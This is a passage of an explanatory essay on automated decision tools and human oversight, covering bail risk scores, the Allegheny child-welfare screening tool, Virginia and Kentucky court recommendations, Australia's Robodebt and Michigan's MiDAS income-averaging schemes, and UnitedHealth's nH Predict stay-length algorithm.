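About 90% of the judges chose whom to release less well than the algorithm. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been had they followed the algorithm's ranking. A rough estimate is that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random (standard error 14 points). Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. The number of incidents would not have fallen, because the judges released only 83% of defendants, so misconduct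 under their decisions involved about 13% of all defendants, compared with 14.7% if everyone had been released.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This weakens the defence that the judges cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did and had similar years of experience, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little.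 They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, but the gap between judges was not just luck, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second.

The two bail studies measure different things, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. The Dane County study penalized the PSA for recommending cash bail more often than the judge ordered it, while the mid-Atlantic comparison removes any such difference in harshness. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them, which a county could correct by raising the threshold. The tools and courts also differed, so neither result can be assumed to hold in another county.

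### When an override helps

Some simple arithmetic shows why frequent overrides can do harm even when the person making them is competent. Suppose a machine is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions and a person in 80%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is. In 1,000 cases the results would be:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
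|---|---:|---:|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

They disagree in 260 cases, and the machine is wrong in 80 of those, or about 31%. A person who overrules it at every disagreement corrects 80 mistakes and introduces 180 new ones, which brings the number of right decisions down from 900 to 800. If *m* is the machine's accuracy and *h* the human's, the share of disagreements in which the machine is wrong is

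*h*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)],

and this exceeds one half only when *h* is greater than *m*. The odds are worse if the two tend to fail on the same cases. If both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, the machine would be wrong in only 40 of 180 disagreements, or 22%.

A person who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve on its results by overruling it selectively. Suppose in 100 of the 1,000 cases the person has relevant evidence that the machine lacks, as the cleaner's caseworker does when she has the payslips. In those 100 cases, she is right 95 times and the machine is right 60 times. If she overrules it only in those cases, the number of right decisions rises from 900 to 935. Her accuracy across all cases matters less than whether she can recognise when she knows more.

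Judges may find that difficult. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish two kinds of information that reach a judge but not the software. Some of it may be relevant, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and the rest is noise, including the judge's own tiredness and a defendant's manner in court. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges seem to have acted on too much noise.

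The arithmetic also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A judge who thinks needless detention is much worse than mistaken release could reasonably reject a recommendation to detain that is probably right. If the machine were wrong in 31% of such disagreements, a judge should reject its advice if they consider a needless detention more than 2.25 times as bad as a mistaken release (180 ÷ 80).

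### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had the kind of extra knowledge that makes overrides worthwhile. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used its records on each family to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. The tool displayed the label "mandatory" for removal scores of 18 or more, but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

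The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong values into the tool, often zeros in place of a family's real history. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some families got a score that was much too low, and others got the "mandatory" label by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to study errors that no ethics board would let researchers plant in real reports of child abuse. It recalculates the scores that staff should have seen up to December 2017.

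Staff took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the share among families whose correct score warranted the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%. They investigated 66% of the families labelled "mandatory" on screen, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others.

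The visits suggest that staff had noticed real problems. In that middle band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others they visited. This is better evidence than the recalculated score, which is what the model should have produced but may still be wrong about a child. But opening a case is also a human judgement, and nobody visited the families whom the hotline staff had screened out, so the selective-labels problem applies too.

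Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the top band, an inflated score made no clear difference to their decisions. Still, 57% of families with a mistaken "mandatory" label were investigated, though some of them may have needed an investigation anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the staff's success, none of which they could test. Staff heard the call and had time to open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had used a zero. They had also learned to judge these cases before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would catch as many errors. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or staff might have relied on it instead of checking the records themselves.

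The type of error probably mattered as well. A bail judge who overrules a score is usually replacing a statistical forecast with their own, and people are often worse than statistical models at forecasting behaviour. The hotline staff could catch some errors by reading the file, because the tool was using wrong information about a family's past.

### Judges with other aims

An override can look like a mistake when the judge has an aim that the score doesn't account for. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who barely missed it, and their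 sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison or jail received one.

Virginia locked up about as many non-violent offenders as before, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges continued to treat youth as a reason for mercy, as courts traditionally have, because they consider the young less to blame. The score counted youth against defendants because young people reoffend more. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. In the version of the study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether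 the judges were wrong to prevent this depends on the purpose of sentencing, so it can't be decided from reoffending rates alone.

The judges' discretion allowed leniency toward young defendants, but it also left room for racial disparity, which is harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Young defendants received sentences roughly a quarter shorter than older defendants did, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others.

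The score was also a weak guide. In randomly chosen pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the reoffender had the higher score 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more elaborate model with far more data reached only 59.1%. Tools used at bail hearings do better on this measure, at 64% to 73% in one set of studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. Even so, they conclude in their review that risk scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions.

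### Recommendations as protection from blame

Kentucky's judges responded more strongly to risk levels when the state added a recommendation. Court staff already rated each arrested person as low, moderate or high risk and could tell the judge the rating over the phone. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

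The recommendation appears to have influenced judges beyond the information it carried, since they could already learn the risk level. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, from a base of 31%. Decisions in high-risk cases, which had no recommendation, hardly changed.

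Albright also looked at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk, where people were much alike but only those below the line got the recommendation. In these cases, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, or about 40%. Part of that rise could have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them and some had not done so before. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised the rate by 30–40%.

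Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. The selective-labels problem makes blame lopsided. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but when a judge jails someone harmless, nobody can prove it. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge compares two costs:

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame if it happens

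cost of money bail = chance that the person stays in jail × cost of jailing them

Suppose the chance of misconduct after release is 20% and the judge's blame for it would be 10 on some scale. The expected loss from release is then 2. If the expected loss from money bail is 1.5, the judge sets bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, the blame might fall to 6 and the expected loss from release to 1.2. The judge then releases the same person, even though the forecast has not changed.

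The Kentucky data fit this account but don't prove it, because they contain no measure of blame. Judges may instead have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what their colleagues considered normal. Evidence from Virginia gives the blame theory some support. The state's separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield". Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

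A risk score can also expose officials to blame when they choose a more lenient course than the software recommends. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a killing, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described a similar pressure when software marks someone as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

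## Automatic debts and fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

The bail judges and the staff of the Allegheny County hotline saw each case before a decision took effect. In the 2010s, Australia's federal government and the state of Michigan introduced systems that could decide against someone without an official opening the file. Australia's system, which the public called Robodebt, billed people for welfare payments they had supposedly received in error. Michigan's, called MiDAS, accused unemployed people of fraud and fined them. Both relied on the same faulty calculation, which spread a person's income evenly over a period in which they had earned it unevenly.

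### How averaging creates a debt

Imagine a benefit that pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar above $150 that the person earns in that fortnight. A warehouse worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She draws the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, has no income in any of them, and is entitled to every payment. But the tax office holds only a total for the year. Divided by 26 fortnights, $26,000 comes to $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have been earning $1,000 while telling the benefits office that she earned nothing. On that basis, each payment should have been lower by

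0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425,

and after 13 payments she appears to owe $5,525. For someone with no income while on benefits, the false debt is

fortnights on benefits × rate of reduction × (averaged income − income allowed without reduction),

provided that the averaged income exceeds the allowance and the reduction is no larger than the benefit itself.

Averaging does no harm to people who earn the same amount every fortnight of the year. It can also miss a real debt. If the worker had stayed on benefits all year and earned an undeclared $300 every second fortnight, she would owe $75 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $975. Her average would be exactly $150 a fortnight, so the software would not detect the debt.

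Australian law bases each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, so that help arrives when someone has little or no money. Averaging therefore works worst for casual workers and students, whose hours change from week to week, and many of them claim benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts calculated by hand, according to a summary of the later official inquiry, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The figure counts any difference, in either direction, so it doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

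### Taking the officers out

Human Services had been comparing tax records with claimants' declarations for years. Computers found the mismatches, and compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of them a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer would read the file and contact the claimant. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer would require the employer to give more detail about what it had paid. One phone call to the warehouse worker's employer would have reduced her debt to zero. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, describes this review process in the overview of her findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

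Under Robodebt the tax figure alone was enough to create a debt, unless the person could disprove it. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had been reviewing in a year. Holmes found that keeping staff out of the process was critical to the savings the government wanted. The government expected a package of welfare measures, with Robodebt as the largest part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

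The estimate was too optimistic. The department had counted 866,857 possible overpayments across three financial years and expected to recover A$1.1 billion from them, or about A$1,270 each. But a mismatch is not always an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years. Holmes thought those files had probably yielded most of the money there was to find.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised the department that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal going to Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. The proposal, which Cabinet approved, said that no legislation was necessary and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

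Two of the officials who developed the idea told the inquiry that averaging had "always been used" to calculate debts. This was partly true, because officers had occasionally averaged a person's income, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Averaging can give the right answer under those conditions, and the inquiry accepted that it was legitimate. When the department removed officers from the process, it also removed the step that had made averaging reliable.

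### Bills that people had to disprove

Each letter gave an income figure and a period of employment, and told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. It gave no telephone number for the compliance team. According to the Commission's overview, department staff left it out on purpose, after taking advice on "behavioural insights", so that people would have to use the website. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers there too.

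Many people never saw the letter. The department sent it to the last address it had or to an online government account, and it concerned benefits from up to five years earlier. If people did not respond, the software averaged their income and issued a debt, which some first heard about from a debt collector. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most people would end up with an averaged debt.

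Answering could lead to just as large a debt. The website showed people their employer's name and their earnings for the period, often a whole financial year, and asked them to confirm the details. The warehouse worker would have recognised $26,000 as correct and confirmed it. Nobody warned people in her position that the software would then spread the total over the whole period.

People needed payslips to contest the figures, but the department's website had advised them to keep these for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some claimants did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. Dutch parents faced similar demands for old paperwork when the authorities reclaimed their childcare benefits. The Australian department also added a 10% penalty because it assumed that any debt was the person's fault. The penalty would have brought the warehouse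 worker's bill to $6,077.50. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76% of everyone the online system had processed.

Officials defended averaging as a "last resort", used only when someone had been given the chance to provide better information and hadn't done so. This would be reasonable if nearly everyone received the letter, understood it and could find the documents. But 60% of people didn't respond, which is better evidence of a problem with the letters than of what those people earned. The argument also shifts the burden of proof from the officer, who previously had to find evidence that a debt existed, to the recipient, who now had to find evidence against it.

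The scheme also failed to deliver the intended savings on staff. The website deleted some people's declared income, counted some employers twice, and sometimes stopped working altogether. The department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. It had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and it never reached the promised savings.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

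People who received a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. At the first level, the tribunal heard welfare cases in private, normally without anyone from the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Kyrou (2024), *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who was then the tribunal's president, gives the inquiry's count. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114. Some of these decisions must have come after the government abandoned the method in late 2019, so fewer could have served as a warning.

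Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, asked the department to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department sent no one, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and didn't discuss whether averaging was lawful. In March 2017 Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

The department followed Carney's orders in that one case and continued to average everyone else's income. It never appealed any of the first-level decisions against it to the tribunal's second level, which usually publishes its decisions. It also didn't tell tribunal members hearing later cases about those first-level decisions. Each new claimant therefore had to make the argument again, usually without knowing that others had already won it.

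The department justified not appealing by saying that tribunal members disagreed among themselves, and the 114 decisions in its favour show that they did. But resolving such disagreements is one purpose of a second level of appeal. The department's lawyers also had a less defensible reason. In a May 2018 recommendation quoted by Kyrou, they advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Commission's conclusion that the lack of appeals had "shielded" the government from bad publicity.

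Ignorance inside the department also played a part. By law, the head of Social Services had to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody had told the head about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Ms Bundy, the manager of the Human Services appeals branch, told the inquiry she had not read the 2017 ruling. She said that 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That would have been about 33 each, on top of their other work. But the branch only needed someone to be responsible for noticing when many decisions rejected the same method for the same reason.

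The country's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, also had a chance to spot the pattern when he opened an investigation in early 2017 and asked whether averaging was legal. Social Services gave him new internal advice supporting its use as a last resort, and sent the unfavourable 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. His April 2017 report criticised many technical problems but concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was sound.

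Four years later, the judge who approved the first compensation settlement said the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court for a final answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes him.

### The court cases of 2019

In August 2018, Clayton Utz, an outside law firm advising the government, wrote in a draft advice that the department could not determine someone's entitlement by averaging tax data. The department did not ask the firm to complete the advice, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

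Two women then challenged their debts in the Federal Court, where the government could no longer keep the issue private. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt because her income had been irregular. Human Services recalculated the debt from other evidence rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling. It found that she owed nothing and hoped that this would end the case. An agency can use this tactic repeatedly, dropping the debt of each person who reaches court while continuing to bill the rest.

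In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the period the employer reported. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, in November, but this time the settlement came with a declaration by the court that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. Lawyers filed a class action on behalf of other recipients the same day.

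According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment in the class action (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of just over A$4,000 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts. In May 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest.

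Some of these people had made mistakes when declaring irregular earnings and still owed money after officials recalculated their debts from better evidence. Holmes concluded that nobody knows how many of the recovered debts would have been too small to justify the cost of collecting them. It was unlawful to determine each person's debt from a figure that could not establish it.

### Compensation and investigations up to 2026

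The class action was first settled in June 2021 for A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the payments to claimants as interest, in effect for the time they went without their money. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made public many thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants used them to challenge the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their conduct and the harm it caused.

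This allegation never went to trial. The parties reached a new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026 after setting aside the old orders. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. Of this new amount, A$475 million is for compensation, but A$35 million of that goes to the company that helped fund the litigation. Most people who paid money they did not owe can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further proof. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that a false debt caused them a loss. Anyone who suffered serious harm can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

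Unlike the first settlement, the new one required claimants to register. SBS reported that about 125,000 had done so by June 2026, less than a third of the number whom the government had wrongly billed. Beach's judgment records a group member's objection that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they needed to register. As with the original letters, the outcome depends on whether someone notices and answers an official message. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, says that the claimants' lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying individual claims in mid-2028, more than a decade after the first debts.

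The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, an official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The other four had not acted corruptly. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and criminal courts could not use key admissions made during its investigation.

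These findings make it harder to describe Robodebt as a software failure. The program performed the calculation its designers had specified. Officials misled two of the institutions that might have stopped the scheme, which better code would not have prevented.

### From averaged wages to fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to make fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced the system. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while unemployed workers claimed benefits by the week, so the agency compared the two by averaging each quarter's wages across its weeks.

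A roofer might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, be laid off, and claim $300 a week in benefits for the remaining seven. His wages average $600 a week over the quarter, so he appears to have worked all 13 weeks and hidden it while collecting $2,100.

Australia's software would have turned this into a debt with a 10% penalty. Michigan's agency treated it as fraud, with a penalty of up to 400%. The roofer would have had to repay $2,100 and pay a fine of up to $8,400, although he had followed the rules. Fraud also requires intent, and even a real mismatch between two sets of wage records can't show what someone intended.

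The notices gave people little chance to explain. Claimants who later sued the state complained that the agency had sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer checked, often because they had stopped claiming. Claimants had ten days to answer the questionnaires, which asked whether they had deliberately given false information but didn't set out the evidence against them. The system could treat a failure to answer as support for a finding of fraud, so, as in Australia, people who never saw the message were the easiest to rule against.

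*UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) describes a 2015 analysis by the state legislature's fiscal agency, which found that Michigan's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The article links part of this growth to MiDAS. It would be hard to prove that the income made officials slower to question the system, but it could easily have misled them about how well the system was working, because fines wrongly charged to honest people look the same in the accounts as fines charged to fraudsters.

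### What the Michigan review found

In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases alone. It then reviewed 62,784 unappealed findings that MiDAS had helped to produce, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The findings fell into two groups. The first came from cases that MiDAS had decided by itself, and the second from cases that it had started and then passed to an investigator.

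| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The difference suggests that investigators prevented mistakes, but it can't show how many, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send them. If the computer tended to refer cases with stronger evidence, the investigators' group would have had fewer reversals even if they had signed every finding without reading it. Claimants who replied to the questionnaire might also have been more likely to get an investigator, and their replies would have given the investigator better information.

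The review also understates how much investigators helped, because it included only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. When an investigator cleared someone, there was no finding to review, so the 44% leaves out the errors that investigators caught. A fair test would have sent a random half of the computer's cases to investigators and then compared how many people in each half the agency wrongly accused.

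The agency said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Three months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), had explained the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed as evidence that someone had worked in a particular week. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of the people affected may have hidden earnings and others, like the roofer, had hidden nothing, but the agency had no evidence to tell them apart.

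Those reversals also show the limits of adding an investigator. About 4,900 people had a fraud finding based on averaged wages even though a staff member had been involved in the case. The investigators may have trusted the computer too readily, but they may equally have been following the agency's own rule, in which case even careful investigators would have reached the wrong answer. Only 13% of the 14,454 cases reviewed by that point were reversed for other reasons. In some of these, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In others, the relevant information had arrived after the decision and had been in the agency's files ever since.

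News reports often give the error rate of MiDAS as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review, MIRS News Service reports, and it appears to refer to the fully automated cases that the agency examined in 2016, of which there were more than 20,000. The 85% covers a larger set. If the final 40,195 cases include a first batch of about 20,000 with 93% reversed, the agency must have reversed around 77% of the rest:

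(0.85 × 40,195 − 0.93 × 20,000) ÷ 20,195 ≈ 0.77

So the two percentages are compatible, although the calculation is rough. The agency's total grew from about 50,000 cases in May 2017 to 62,784 in August, without explanation. It is unclear whether the later fraud findings were more often correct or the later reviewers were less willing to reverse them. Neither percentage is MiDAS's overall error rate, because both cover only fraud findings that people had not appealed.

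### The cost of an appeal

The agency had resolved another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period through appeals. That is about 7% of the total, so the great majority of wrong findings would have stood if the state had relied on people to challenge them. (Patients refused care by American health insurers seldom appeal either.) People who did go to a hearing had a reasonable chance of success. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds. The agency attributed this to facts that people presented at hearings but had not given it before. This is probably true of many cases, but the agency's questionnaires did so little to obtain those facts that it is a weak defence of the system.

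Holmes wrote that to challenge a debt in Australia, a claimant needed confidence and some idea of how the department had calculated the debt, which was virtually impossible to work out from its documents. Citron's objection to weighing the cost of an expert against a single claim applies here to an unusually large number of claims. The 2026 settlement allows A$13.5 million for the claimants' legal costs, or about A$31 for each of the 433,000 people the government had billed.

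Michigan's claimants also needed a collective case to win damages. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. Democrats in the state legislature objected that the refunds did not cover late fees and court costs, and union leaders wanted the state to pay interest. The Democratic leader in the state senate said some families had gone bankrupt. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages over the violation of their constitutional right to due process. Later that year the state agreed to settle a class action for $20 million, separate from the earlier refunds.

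### Making one ruling count for everyone

The US Department of Labor rejected quarterly averaging, which removed the basis for a whole class of findings in Michigan, including those against people who had never replied to a letter. Thousands of individual appeals had not achieved this. A 2017 Michigan law then required a person to verify computer-generated findings before the agency could treat them as fraud. This should catch cases where the evidence is obviously incomplete, but it would have done much less for the people whom investigators had already accused on the basis of averaged wages.

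Australia has tried to change what happens after someone wins a tribunal case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department track tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended opening the rules inside automated systems to independent experts and giving a public body the power to audit those systems. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its president must publish decisions that the president considers legally significant, and must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems found in its cases. The tribunal can also order a department to attend a hearing, so a member in Carney's position would no longer have to hear a case without the department present.

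The most important addition is a panel of senior members that can hear a case raising a wider issue and make a guidance decision. Other members who aren't judges must take that decision into account in similar cases, though it does not bind them as a court ruling would. Kyrou thought that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest, more than two and a half years before the government gave up averaging.

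He also acknowledged that a department that expects to lose can avoid a panel decision by first offering the claimant a favourable settlement, as Human Services tried to do in *Masterton*. The president could still warn ministers and ask a separate council to investigate and report to Parliament. Neither step would oblige the department to stop, but the public would know if it continued.

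## Algorithms that limit care in US health insurance

Most of the people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud never appealed. Americans also seldom appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay for their care, although those who do usually win. The clearest figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an article by a critic of the industry. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

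### Why insurers watch the length of a stay

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors, hospitals and nursing homes for each service, which rewards them for providing more. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a set amount per member, so it gains by paying for less care. It controls spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, almost two per member.

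Nursing-home care after a hospital stay is expensive, and how long a patient needs it is debatable. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days after a three-day hospital stay. An investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes how nursing homes for decades made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible. Some billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need or never received. Many experts think these patients would often do better at home.

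A company called naviHealth offered to manage the care of insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital, in return for a share of any savings. In 2020 UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in a deal valued at $2.5 billion.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

One of naviHealth's main products is an algorithm called nH Predict. It uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people among about six million past patients. From their records, it estimates how long the new patient will stay in a nursing home and what help she will need afterwards.

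Suppose the five closest matches for a woman with a broken hip stayed 10, 13, 16, 20 and 31 days. If the software averaged them, it would predict 18 days. That would help her family decide when to order a walking frame and arrange home visits. But two of the five stayed longer than 18 days, one by almost two weeks, and the average can't show whether she will too.

The records may also mislead, because they show how long people stayed and not how long they needed to stay. If some patients left because their insurer stopped paying, the software would treat stays that were too short as normal. When Ross and Herman wrote in 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how well the predictions worked in practice.

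Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, had a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The nH Predict algorithm estimated that she would be ready for discharge in 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes showed that she was in extreme pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings on care, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled in her favour.

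### A target of one per cent

Staff had reasons to treat the prediction as more than a planning aid. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) describes how naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, then narrowed it to 1%. Potter cites internal company documents for the 1% target and dates it to 2023. In its own summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT writes that employees who did not keep to the predictions could lose their jobs.

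For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left no room for a slow recovery. STAT calls it an "overall" target, however, so managers may have compared averages across many patients. This would be less strict, because long stays and short ones partly cancel out:

typical gap for the average = typical gap for one patient ÷ √(number of patients)

Suppose the typical stay is 18 days and individual stays usually differ from the prediction by about seven days. Even if the predictions were right on average and nobody interfered, the average stay of 20 patients would typically differ from the average prediction by 1.6 days, or 9%. It would take about 1,500 patients to reduce that typical difference to 1%. The target might therefore be harmless for a whole region, but an employee with 20 patients could meet it reliably only by making the patients'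 stays fit the predictions.

The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that some naviHealth employees argued that a patient needed more time, but the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Automation bias is one possible explanation. Unlike the students in Skitka's flight simulations, people at naviHealth worked for a company that had set a target, so some may have followed the prediction even though they knew it was wrong.

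### UnitedHealth's account

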